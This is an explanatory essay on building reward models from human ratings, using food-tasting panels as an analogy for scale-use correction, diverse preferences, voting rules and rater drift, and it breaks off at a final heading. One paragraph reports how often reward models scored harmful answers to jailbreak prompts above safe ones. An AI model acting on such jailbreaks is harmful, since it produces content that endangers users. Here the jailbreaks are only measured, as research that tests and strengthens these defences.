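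Raters can agree with one another even when the scale they're using doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models agreed fairly well on whether comments called for violence, but the thresholds for that question were out of order, so a higher answer didn't consistently mean a more violent comment.

### When a correction changes the decision

A correction like Raj's can't change which of two answers a given rater is predicted to prefer, provided that the slope is positive. If the rewards are r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the difference between the corrected scores is

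(αr<sub>A</sub> + β) − (αr<sub>B</sub> + β) = α(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>).

The level cancels, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. Raj's results fit the proof. The model predicted 68.34 percent of choices correctly whether it used the single line or shrinkage, and only one of the 1,394 corrected slopes was negative.

The slope does change how confident the prediction is. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rater with a slope of 0.4 a 60 percent chance of choosing A, and a rater with a slope of 1.6 an 83 percent chance. Raj's correction improved the fit between predicted probabilities and people's choices by 5.7 percent on the standard measure, although a minority of raters accounted for the gain.

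Correction can reverse a decision based on several people's combined scores. Suppose Eva scores recipe A 8 points above recipe B, while Finn scores B 16 points above A. The average favors B by 4 points. If their slopes for liking are also 0.4 and 1.6, dividing by those slopes gives Eva a 20-point preference for A and Finn a 10-point preference for B, so the corrected average favors A by 5 points. The raw average gave Finn more influence only because he spreads his scores further apart.

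Scale also matters when an optimizer weighs the reward against a cost or penalty. In RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Raj tested the correction in a reinforcement-learning run on PRISM. Performance with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point. Performance with the corrected reward did not collapse, and was 2.16 points higher on a judge's reward scale. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with one pair of models.

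In another experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new language models on the labels. Accuracy on unseen raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if each pair came from a single rater, the proof implies that the correction hardly changed the labels, so the gains may have come from the relabeling itself rather than the correction.

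### Habit or perception

All of these methods correct for differences in how people report what they perceive, but the scores alone don't show whether Finn has a habit of using big numbers or tastes a bigger difference between the yogurts.

*Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) gives an example in which three people rate the sweetness of glucose and sucrose using any numbers they like. They answer 4 and 8, 50 and 100, and 0.3 and 0.6. Rescaling the answers so that sucrose always scores 25 gives all three people 12.5 and 25. The third person may taste far more sweetness than the others, but neither the original nor the rescaled numbers would show it.

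One remedy is to have people rate something unrelated on the same scale. Wee, Tan and Forde (2018), in *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners*, had 40 people rate the sweetness of drinks and the heaviness of weights. People who gave higher heaviness scores also tended to give higher sweetness scores (correlation 0.47). *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* reports almost the same correlation, 0.46, between heaviness and the bitterness of a compound called PROP. Since there is no obvious reason for ratings of weight and taste to be related, both studies attributed the correlation to how people use the scale. To correct for this, Wee and colleagues divided the group's average heaviness score by each person's own, then multiplied that person's sweetness scores by the result. If the group average was 20 and someone scored the weights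 at 30, that person's sweetness score of 45 would be reduced to 30.

The sensation used for comparison has to be unrelated to the taste under study. Bartoshuk and colleagues at first used the saltiness of salt water to compare how bitter PROP tastes to different people. They later found that salt also tastes stronger to "supertasters", the people who find PROP extremely bitter, so their correction had hidden part of the difference in bitterness they wanted to measure.

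Comparing a panelist's ratings across many attributes can also help separate scoring habits from sensitivity. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits each slope into a general part, which it treats as a scoring habit, and a part specific to one attribute, which it treats as sensitivity. Across 187 datasets, the specific part varied more between panelists for aroma and flavor than for texture and appearance. In *Impact of Fruit Piece Structure in Yogurts*, some panelists used the whole scale for coconut flavor and others used only part of it, which the study attributed to scale use. But if the second group used the whole scale for other attributes, they may have been less sensitive to coconut.

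When people rate how much they like something, the slope can reflect what they value. Raj found that differences in values accounted for most of the variation in slopes on PRISM, and noise in the ratings accounted for much less. A person who dislikes what the reward model scores highly might have a true slope of −0.5. With ω = 0.25 and a group slope of 1.0, shrinkage changes that to 0.63, and the model then predicts that this person likes what most people like, only less strongly. The correction made predictions worse for 28 percent of PRISM's raters, and Raj recommends checking how it affects minorities.

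## Building rewards for people who like different things

Correcting for how people use the rating scale makes their scores easier to compare, but they may still like different yogurts. When tastes differ, a developer has to decide whose liking the reward model should predict, and knowing why people disagree helps. They may perceive the yogurt differently, have learned to like different things, or have eaten it in different settings.

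### Why people disagree

Genes affect how strongly people taste some compounds. In *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* (2024), Nolden, Behrens and colleagues had 243 people rate the bitterness of PROP, a compound that supertasters find extremely bitter. Variants of the taste-receptor gene TAS2R38 accounted for 29 percent of the variation in ratings of the strongest solution, and variants of another, TAS2R4, for about 8 percent.

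A single gene can have a large or tiny effect on how people perceive a smell. *From musk to body odor* (Li, Kamarck and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,000 people in China and a smaller group in New York. One variant accounted for 22 percent of the variation in how strong the Chinese group found β-ionone, an aroma compound in raspberries and tomatoes, and 32 percent in the New York group. For androstenone, a compound in the meat of male pigs, the best-known variants accounted for only 2.5 percent. Most people with two copies of another variant couldn't smell Galaxolide, a musk. Such differences may be one reason the panel that tested the principal odor map agreed so poorly on "musk".

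Coriander is the most famous example of genes affecting taste, but one of the weakest. *A genetic variant near olfactory receptor genes influences cilantro preference* (Eriksson, Wu and colleagues, 2012) reports that 14 percent of 14,604 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe said fresh coriander tasted like soap. Each copy of one variant lowered the odds of reporting a soapy taste by 19 percent, but the variant explained only about 0.5 percent of the differences between people. In a separate group, each copy lowered the odds of disliking coriander by 8 percent.

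*African Gene Flow Reduces Beta-Ionone Anosmia/Hyposmia Prevalence in Admixed Malagasy Populations* (Razafindrazaka, Pereda-Loth and colleagues, 2021) also found that genotype affected liking less than perception. In the study, 235 students in Madagascar rated the intensity and pleasantness of β-ionone from 1 to 7. Students with two copies of the less sensitive variant gave it an average of 3.2 for intensity and 4.2 for pleasantness, while those with none gave it 4.4 and 5.0. The study's F values imply that genotype accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in intensity but only 5 percent of the variation in pleasantness.

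Most of the students also took a detection test, in which they tried to pick the one vial in four that contained the odor. Even at the highest concentration, 75 percent of those with two copies of the less sensitive variant chose the wrong vial, as would be expected from guessing. The test has a right answer, so a difference in results can't be explained by what people like or how they give scores.

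People also learn to like foods by eating them. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies* (Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen, 2026), 70 Danish adults ate 12 portions of fava beans over three weeks. Liking rose significantly among the 22 who ate them plain, but not among those who ate them with barbecue spice or oil. The evidence is limited because there was no comparison group that didn't eat the beans. Five people also dropped out of the plain group and none dropped out of the others, which may have removed people who had grown tired of the beans.

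Repeated exposure can also make people like a food or drink less. The review *How we learn to like* describes studies in which people at first preferred a strong iced tea but later preferred a weaker one, and in which the sweetest soda lost the most appeal. A reward model trained on ratings of first sips could therefore favor recipes that people tire of.

Culture seems to matter less than individual taste, at least for smells. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian and colleagues, 2022), 225 people from nine cultures ranked smells from most to least pleasant. The molecule explained 41 percent of the variation in rankings, individual differences 54 percent and culture 6 percent. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 394 people in Tanzania, Pakistan,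 Papua and Scotland. The cultures' average rankings of 11 smells had a mean correlation of 0.79. Familiarity explained 13.5 percent of the variation in liking, although people may also be more willing to say they know a smell they enjoy.

The setting can also change how much people like a food, but not reliably. In *Exploring the Effects of Immersive Virtual Reality Environments on Sensory Perception*, people unknowingly tasted identical pieces of chocolate and liked the one they ate in a virtual countryside more than the one they ate in a sensory booth. In *High-Quality, High-Impact Augmented Virtuality System*, a simulated sports bar made people like mayonnaise more but didn't significantly change how much they liked sausage, beer or orange nectar.

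To tell these causes apart, a developer has to vary one thing at a time. If two people who disagree about a yogurt also differ on a detection test, or still rate its bitterness differently after the developer corrects for how each person uses the scale, they probably perceive it differently. If they perceive the same bitterness and only one enjoys it, experience is a more likely cause, and several weeks of repeated tasting can test that. Serving the same person the same yogurt in two places isolates the effect of the setting. Each comparison needs repeat tastings because people aren't fully consistent. In the study by Li and colleagues, the correlation between a person's repeated ratings was about 0.7.

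The reason people's preferences differ determines which part of the two-stage reward h(a(x)) to change. People who taste more bitterness than the panel does need a different a, which predicts what a sample is like, while people who taste the same bitterness but enjoy it need a different h, which predicts liking. The setting can be an extra input to the model if someone recorded it.

### Mapping preferences

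Sensory scientists look for patterns in liking with preference mapping, which puts products and consumers on the same map.

Internal preference mapping builds its map from liking scores alone. An analyst makes a table with a row for each yogurt and a column for each consumer, then subtracts each consumer's average so that generous scorers don't stand out. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the scores vary most, and the top two become the axes of the map. Each yogurt is a point, and each consumer is an arrow pointing toward the yogurts that person likes. Consumers with similar tastes have arrows that point in similar directions. To interpret the axes, the analyst checks which attributes, as rated by a trained panel, rise or fall along them.

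External preference mapping starts with the panel's attributes instead. The analyst condenses them into a map that places yogurts with similar profiles close together, then uses regression to predict each consumer's liking from the yogurts' positions. The result is easier to turn into a recipe because the axes correspond to known attributes. But the map emphasizes the largest differences the panel found between the yogurts, which consumers may not care about.

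The regression can take two forms. With a single axis, sweetness s, the vector model is a straight line:

liking = a + bs.

The ideal-point model adds a curve:

liking = a + bs + cs².

If c is negative, liking peaks at a sweetness of −b/(2c). Suppose someone gives scores of 5, 7, 7 and 5 to yogurts with a sweetness of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The best straight line is flat, which suggests that this person doesn't care about sweetness. The ideal-point model fits the scores exactly with a = 1, b = 2.5 and c = −0.25, and puts the ideal at 5. The ideal-point model needs more data, though. On a map with two axes, the vector model has three unknowns per consumer and the full ideal-point model has six. With only six yogurts, the full ideal-point model can fit almost any scores perfectly, including random ones.

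Finally, the analyst groups consumers by their preferences. A common method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of preference profiles and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then replaces each profile with the average of its group and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

Segmentation takes many more people than an ordinary liking test, because each segment needs about as many people as a whole consumer panel. To get 100 people from a segment that makes up a fifth of buyers, a developer has to recruit about 500.

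Clustering also divides people into segments when their tastes don't differ. Suppose everyone likes yogurts A and B equally, but each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If an analyst groups people by which yogurt they scored higher, one group will seem to prefer A by an average of 1.7 points and the other B by the same amount. Both preferences disappear when the same people score the yogurts again.

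Real segments are unstable for the same reason. If half of people prefer A by 1 point and half prefer B by 1 point, that much error puts 32 percent of people in the wrong group. Averaging four tastings of each yogurt reduces this to 17 percent. Before building a reward for a segment, a developer should check that segment membership predicts people's scores for yogurts left out of the clustering.

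### When a compromise fails

Suppose an analyst has found two real segments of yogurt eaters, equal in size. On a sweetness scale from 0 to 10, one segment's ideal is 3 and the other's is 7. The best single yogurt depends on how quickly liking falls as sweetness moves away from the ideal.

Tolerant tasters might follow the curve

liking = 9 − 0.5(s − ideal)².

A yogurt with a sweetness of 5 is 2 points from both ideals, so everyone gives it 7. A yogurt at either ideal gets 9 from one segment and 1 from the other, for an average of 5, so the compromise is clearly better.

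Fussy tasters might follow the curve

liking = 1 + 8e<sup>−(s − ideal)²/2</sup>.

A yogurt at either ideal again gets ratings of 9 and 1, for an average of 5.0, but a yogurt at the midpoint now gets only about 2.1 from everyone. With a curve this narrow, the midpoint is the best single yogurt only if the two ideals are no more than 2 points apart.

A developer who tested only the yogurts at 3 and 7 would see nearly identical scores in the two cases, so someone also has to taste the yogurt in the middle to find out whether a compromise would work.

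Even then, averages can hide the segments. For the tolerant tasters, the average of the two curves is exactly

average liking = 7 − 0.5(s − 5)²,

which is also the curve for a single group of people who all want a sweetness of 5 and are never very enthusiastic. A developer who saw only the averages might spend months trying to improve the flavor of the middle yogurt, when selling two yogurts would raise everyone's liking from 7 to 9.

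### What one reward learns from a mixed population

Reward models usually learn from choices, which contain less information than liking scores. Suppose people from the two segments compare yogurts with a sweetness of 3, 5 and 7. One segment always prefers the less sweet yogurt in a pair, and the other always prefers the sweeter one. Each yogurt wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. The choices would be the same whether tasters tolerate yogurts that differ from their favorite, which gives the middle yogurt the highest average liking, or are fussy, which gives it the lowest.

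*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem under the name hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. It proves that comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the highest average value, however many a developer collects.

They also proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on a mixed population ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another option and so depends on the other options. If the yogurts are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and people always choose the one they like more, a yogurt at either ideal beats 65 percent of the others on average, while the one in the middle beats 60 percent. The reward model then scores both ideals above the compromise, which is the wrong order for tolerant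 tasters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on all users' choices makes it mention the grant less often, although poorer students lose far more from the omission than the others gain. A reward model still ranks options correctly by average value if the differences between users that it can't see add the same kind of random variation to every option.

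Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, option A has a mean μ<sub>A</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>A</sub>, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)/√(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)).

This is Thurstone's formula with a separate σ for each option. A large σ suggests that people disagree about an option. To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers calculated

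r² = variance of the means/(variance of the means + average σ²).

They tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the data and the more harmless one in the other half. r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both halves without a record of which question the raters had answered.

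The range of scores also allows more cautious decisions. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25 percent of the time. A distributional model did so 32 percent of the time when it ranked answers in the usual way, but only 13 percent of the time when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each answer's range. This cautious ranking was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66 percent compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

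A distributional model can still miss a split. For the yogurts at 3, 5 and 7, equal means predict the observed 50–50 choices for any values of σ, so the pooled choices don't show that people disagree. Recording who made each choice reveals the split, because each person's choices follow one of two opposite orders.

### Choosing whose liking to maximize

A developer who has identified the segments still has to decide what to do about them. Suppose 70 percent of buyers have an ideal sweetness of 3 and 30 percent have an ideal of 7. For each of four rules, the table gives the best sweetness, the majority's liking and the minority's liking.

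| What the developer maximizes | Tolerant tasters | Fussy tasters |
|---|---|---|
| A score learned from pooled choices | 3 (liking 9.0 and 1.0) | 3 (liking 9.0 and 1.0) |
| Average liking | 4.2 (liking 8.3 and 5.1) | 3 (liking 9.0 and 1.0) |
| Liking in the worst-off segment | 5 (liking 7.0 and 7.0) | 5 (liking 2.1 and 2.1) |
| Each segment's liking separately | 3 and 7 (liking 9.0 and 9.0) | 3 and 7 (liking 9.0 and 9.0) |

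For tolerant tasters, maximizing average liking lowers the majority's score by 0.7 points compared with their ideal yogurt and raises the minority's by 4.1. Protecting the worst-off segment lowers the average only from 7.3 to 7.0. For fussy tasters, protecting the worst-off segment raises the minority's score by about 1 point but lowers the majority's by 7, and nobody wants the resulting yogurt.

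A worst-off rule is also sensitive to how the developer draws the segments. If a few people who dislike all yogurt form their own segment, they'll be the worst off under any recipe, and the rule will select whichever one they dislike least. The smallest segments have the least reliable averages, so the lowest estimate may be low only by chance. A developer could reasonably set a minimum standard instead, such as rejecting any recipe that a well-measured segment scores below 4, and maximize average liking among the rest.

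Separate rewards avoid the compromise, but each one has less data to learn from. The extreme case is a personal reward, which needs a separate h for each person, with its own ideal. The per-rater correction that Raj tested isn't enough, because it is a line with a positive slope and can't change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer.

When a person has given only a few ratings, shrinkage can help by pulling their estimated ideal toward the average for their segment. Suppose someone's ratings suggest an ideal sweetness of 9, with an error variance of 3, and ideals in their segment average 7, with a variance of 1. The weight on the person's own estimate is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the best guess is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.5. The guess moves toward 9 only if further ratings support it.

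Personalized reward models for chatbots still often mispredict what individual users prefer. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences by Ma and colleagues, on which the best reward models reached 75.9 percent accuracy. Predicting a person's choices more accurately may also do little to improve the answers that person receives. On another personalized benchmark, Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the system that used it was only 0.08 to 0.31.

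Demographic groups are a poor substitute for segments based on people's ratings. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how people's scores related to the shared reward. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant link was between gender and how high a person's scores were overall, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation. Grouping people by their ratings looks more promising, since P-GenRM did better than Raj's individual lines on unseen conversations.

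### Combining preferences as a voting problem

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who combine people's preferences are in effect running an election, and should choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a decision, compares such rules. In one of the paper's examples, recast here as a tasting, 23 people rank three yogurts.

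| Tasters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, each yogurt gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the yogurts two at a time. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

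A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would choose C, because it ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count. The data don't make C the correct choice, and 13 of the 23 tasters prefer B to C.

Raters can also manipulate the result. If two of the nine people who rank B first falsely put C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22 and B wins with 24. Paid tasters have little reason to do this, but people who care how a chatbot discusses politics might.

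In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet four reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. The rule must work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, put A above B if everyone does, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. The Borda count breaks the last condition. The yogurts with a sweetness of 3 and 5 tied when the only other option was 7, but 3 beat 5 when the options ranged from 0 to 10.

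Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a developer can avoid it by collecting liking scores, as consumer panels do. Scores can show that a minority's dislike is stronger than the majority's preference. But averaging them assumes that one person's 2-point gain is worth as much as another's. No statistical correction can establish that, so the developer is making a judgment about fairness.

Some disagreements shouldn't be settled by a vote. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is factually correct, the developer should check the facts. Conitzer and colleagues point out that even then, asking a wider range of people makes it less likely that everyone has missed something.

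When a developer can offer more than one option, the choice of options matters as much as their number. In the example with a 70 percent majority, the two recipes with the highest average liking could have a sweetness of 4.2 and 4.3, which would do little for the minority. Multi-winner voting rules instead choose a set that represents all the voters, such as one yogurt at 3 and one at 7. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using these rules for chatbots too, by selecting a few answers that together reflect what people want and combining them into one response.

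## Detecting changes in raters over time

A panel that supplies a reward model with data has to work for months, and its scores for the same yogurt may change in that time. ISO 11132, the international standard on the performance of descriptive panels, calls this panel drift and defines it as a change in where a panel rates a constant reference product on the scale, caused by a change in sensitivity or a new bias. It's hard to know whether the product stayed constant. If a yogurt scored 6.0 for sourness in January and 6.8 in March, the same raters may be scoring differently, or the panel's membership, the reference standard or the yogurt may have changed.

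### Four causes of the same shift

| What changed | How it could raise the score | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The raters | They now taste more sourness or use higher numbers | Compare each person's scores for an unchanged control sample with that person's earlier ones |
| The panel's membership | Five of ten raters left, and their replacements score 1.6 points higher | Recalculate both averages using only people who attended both times |
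| The reference standard | The sample that defines a sourness of 8 has weakened, so other samples seem more sour beside it | Make a fresh standard to the same recipe and serve it blind alongside the old one |
| The samples | The yogurt kept fermenting in the refrigerator | Serve a fresh batch blind alongside the stored one, and measure the acidity of both |

Side-by-side tests of a standard and a sample work because the same raters judge both cups in one session, so a change in the raters affects both scores equally.

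Without a fresh sample for comparison, it can be unclear whether a change in ratings comes from the food or the raters. In a study by López-López and colleagues, panelists found stored olives more alike as the sessions went on. The olives may have become more alike in storage, or the panelists may have become worse at telling them apart.

Comparing a panel with others can also help show whether its raters have changed. *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels* describes a project in which six panels scored olive oils and the organizers checked each panel against reference values. If one panel's score for an oil shifts while the other five stay the same, that panel has probably changed. If all six shift together, the oil is more likely to have changed.

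### A monitoring routine

Olive oil panels have unusually detailed procedures because their scores help determine which oils count as extra virgin. The International Olive Council's *Internal Quality Control Guidelines for Sensory Laboratories* (2025) describe two main checks: blind duplicates and reference oils.

For a blind duplicate, tasters score the same oil twice without knowing it. Duplicates should make up at least 9 percent of samples, preferably with one on every tasting day, and appear at random positions. After a holiday or other long break, the panel does this check before it scores any new samples. The panel leader then calculates a precision number for each taster from 6 to 10 duplicated oils:

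PN = Σ(first score − second score)²/n.

A deviation number, DN, measures how far a taster's score is from the panel's median rather than from the taster's own second score. A taster needs more training if either number exceeds 2.0, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.4 points on a 10-point scale.

Duplicates served on the same day don't detect drift. A taster who scores both cups 4.0 in January and both 5.0 in June has a PN of zero each time. If the rest of the panel's scores have risen by the same amount, the DN doesn't change either. Duplicates served on different days can reveal a change, but squaring the differences hides its direction. A taster whose second score is always a point higher gets the same PN as one whose second score is randomly a point higher or lower.

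The monthly reference oil fills this gap because its value comes from outside the panel. Laboratories can use a certified oil, one left over from a test between laboratories, or one that at least three accredited panels have scored. But reference oils also change in storage. The International Olive Council's *Guidelines for the Accomplishment of Requirements of Standard ISO 17025* (2021) therefore tell laboratories to set use-by dates and keep records of storage temperatures.

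Yogurt spoils much sooner than oil, so a yogurt panel can't keep one batch as its control for a year. It needs to make new batches from a recipe with exact weights and a fixed fermentation time, and someone should check each batch's acidity and thickness before serving it. The panel can also make reference standards from a recipe, such as a 2 percent sugar solution, which is easy to make fresh for every session. The leader gives the control a random code like any other sample, since panelists who recognize it may repeat their earlier score.

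When people leave the panel, outgoing and incoming raters should score the same samples for several sessions. If the newcomers consistently score 1.6 points higher, the panel leader can retrain them or record the difference and correct for it. If the two groups can't overlap, written targets can help. In *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements* (2018), a trained panel set intensity targets for 20 red wines, and two new panels of eight inexperienced people then trained to match them. This method works only if the wines haven't changed since the first panel tasted them.

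Raters who stay also need refresher training. *Feasibility of on/at Line Methods to Determine Boar Taint*, a review of ways to detect an unpleasant smell in pork, considers it necessary for consistent results over time. Retraining can itself shift the scores, so the leader should record its date and serve the control before and after it.

### What ISO 11132 requires

The guidelines in ISO 11132, whose current 2021 edition is under review, offer two ways to check a panel. In a dedicated test, panelists score samples like those they normally judge, chosen because they differ on the relevant attributes. Each sample is served equally often, for example two or three times each for three or four samples. The panel leader can instead monitor scores from routine work. Both approaches measure discrimination, repeatability and agreement, which also help to qualify new raters.

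None of these measures detects a shift that the whole panel shares. If ten panelists all score every yogurt 0.8 points higher than in January, they still distinguish the yogurts, repeat their scores and agree with one another. The 2021 edition has brief clauses on following performance over time, but its scope excludes comparing a panel's evaluations from different periods. The 2012 edition covered such comparisons and included worked examples of two kinds of control chart, which the 2021 edition dropped. A panel can therefore follow the current guidelines and still drift unnoticed, unless its leader also charts a control sample.

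### Reading a control chart

A Shewhart chart, a basic control chart, plots the panel's average score for the control sample at each session. Suppose the control averaged 6.0 over many sessions while the panel was stable, and each rater's score for it had a standard deviation of 0.9 between sessions. With ten raters, the panel average has a standard error of 0.9/√10, or about 0.285. Limits two standard errors either side of 6.0 are 5.43 and 6.57, so a session average of 6.8 falls outside them.

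The leader should repeat the test before acting on that reading. A stable panel falls outside these limits in about 5 percent of sessions. If the leader charts 19 attributes that vary independently, at least one will fall outside its limits in 59 percent of sessions. The reading of 6.8 is also just inside limits of three standard errors (5.15 to 6.85). For a taster's score on a reference oil, the International Olive Council treats two standard deviations from the reference value as a warning and three as grounds for retraining. A second reading above 6.57 at the next session would make chance an unlikely explanation, because a stable panel produces two readings in a row beyond the same limit only about once in 1,000 tries.

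The limits are only as accurate as the 6.0 and the 0.9 used to calculate them. If the 6.0 came from a single session, it has its own standard error, so the standard error of the difference is 0.28 × √2, or 0.40, and a rise of 0.8 is no longer outside the limits. The spread between raters within one session is also the wrong figure to use for the 0.9, because it includes lasting differences between people such as Eva and Finn, which don't move the average when the same people attend each time.

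Shewhart charts are slow to reveal small shifts. If the panel's average rises to 6.3 and stays there, a reading will exceed the three-standard-error limit only about once in 40 sessions. A cusum chart, the other kind in the 2012 edition, adds up small deviations. One version adds each reading minus 6.15 to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. At an average of 6.3, the total grows by about 0.15 per session and passes an alarm level of 1.4 after about ten sessions. A stable panel would set off that alarm only once in hundreds of sessions.

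### Scores collected since the last good reading

Suppose the panel scored the control 6.0 on March 1 and 6.8 on March 15, and a repeat test confirms the rise. The shift could have begun any time between those dates, so the developer should hold back every score collected after March 1 until the panel leader finds the cause.

If the control sample had turned sour, the panel's other scores are sound and can go back into the data. If new members caused the shift, the leader can correct for them using the sessions that included both new and old members. If the raters or the reference standard changed, the leader should test a mild control and a strong one. Suppose these normally score 3.0 and 9.0. If they now score 3.8 and 9.8, the leader can reasonably subtract 0.8 from the latest scores. If they score 3.1 and 10.5, the panel is spreading its scores further apart, and subtracting a constant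 would be wrong.

Neither correction is safe for the sessions between March 1 and March 15, because nobody knows how far the panel's scores had shifted by each session. The panel should taste some of those recipes again. A reward model may still be able to learn from score differences within a session. If yogurt A scored 1.5 points above yogurt B on March 8 and the shift raised both scores equally, the difference is still 1.5. Serving a control at every session reduces the number of sessions that have to be set aside. A panel that meets three times a week but checks its control monthly could have to set aside a dozen.

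### Unstable labels in chatbot data

Most preference datasets for chatbots have no planned duplicates, so nobody can check whether a rater would give the same answer twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, the two datasets Raj used to test corrections for scale use. They argue that developers should check whether the answers in RLHF data reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

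The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to accept looser matches, and 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) were inconsistent.

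They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers judged what could have caused each difference and sorted the pairs accordingly.

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 57% | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
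| Error in the rating task | 4 | 9% | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

In the greeting example, the user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and one annotator gave that same exchange all three scores. It seems unlikely that the annotator had a stable opinion of the exchange, although people in PRISM also chose between answers, so the greeting's score may have depended on the alternatives.

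The 57 percent is a share of the large inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The classification is partly circular. The researchers assigned all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, to the "no real preference" group because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. They measured how much scores differed, not whether later scores were higher or lower, so the results show that labels are unstable but not that they drift.

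PluriHarms compared harm ratings of requests that differed only in wording. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased toward leniency. But part of the link could arise simply because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

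### Working conditions as a cause of drift

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful work can change what annotators prefer. An annotator who reads about abuse or suicide all day might come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over ones that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or carry over from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same contractor.

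If strain affects many annotators in the same way, collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the bias. In one of the paper's illustrations, annotators make 20 percent of their choices under strain, which raises the chance that they choose a particular kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The pooled share then rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. For two answers that would otherwise be tied, a Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of

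log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

Optimization can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e<sup>0.12/λ</sup>, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

The paper proposes an audit that looks for labels that shift during a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or across many annotators at once. Analysts would have to rule out changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions, any of which could cause the same shifts. Outsiders without access to the labels could instead give chatbots 200 prompts and measure whether their answers are especially validating when the user is in distress. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B.

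Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't run the audit or the pilot, and their illustrations use assumed figures. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot answers. Even a positive pilot result wouldn't show that strain was the cause, especially since GPT-4o, not human annotators, rated new comparisons for Tulu's preference training. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it properly requires individual annotators' records or a controlled experiment.

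### Anchor items and date terms

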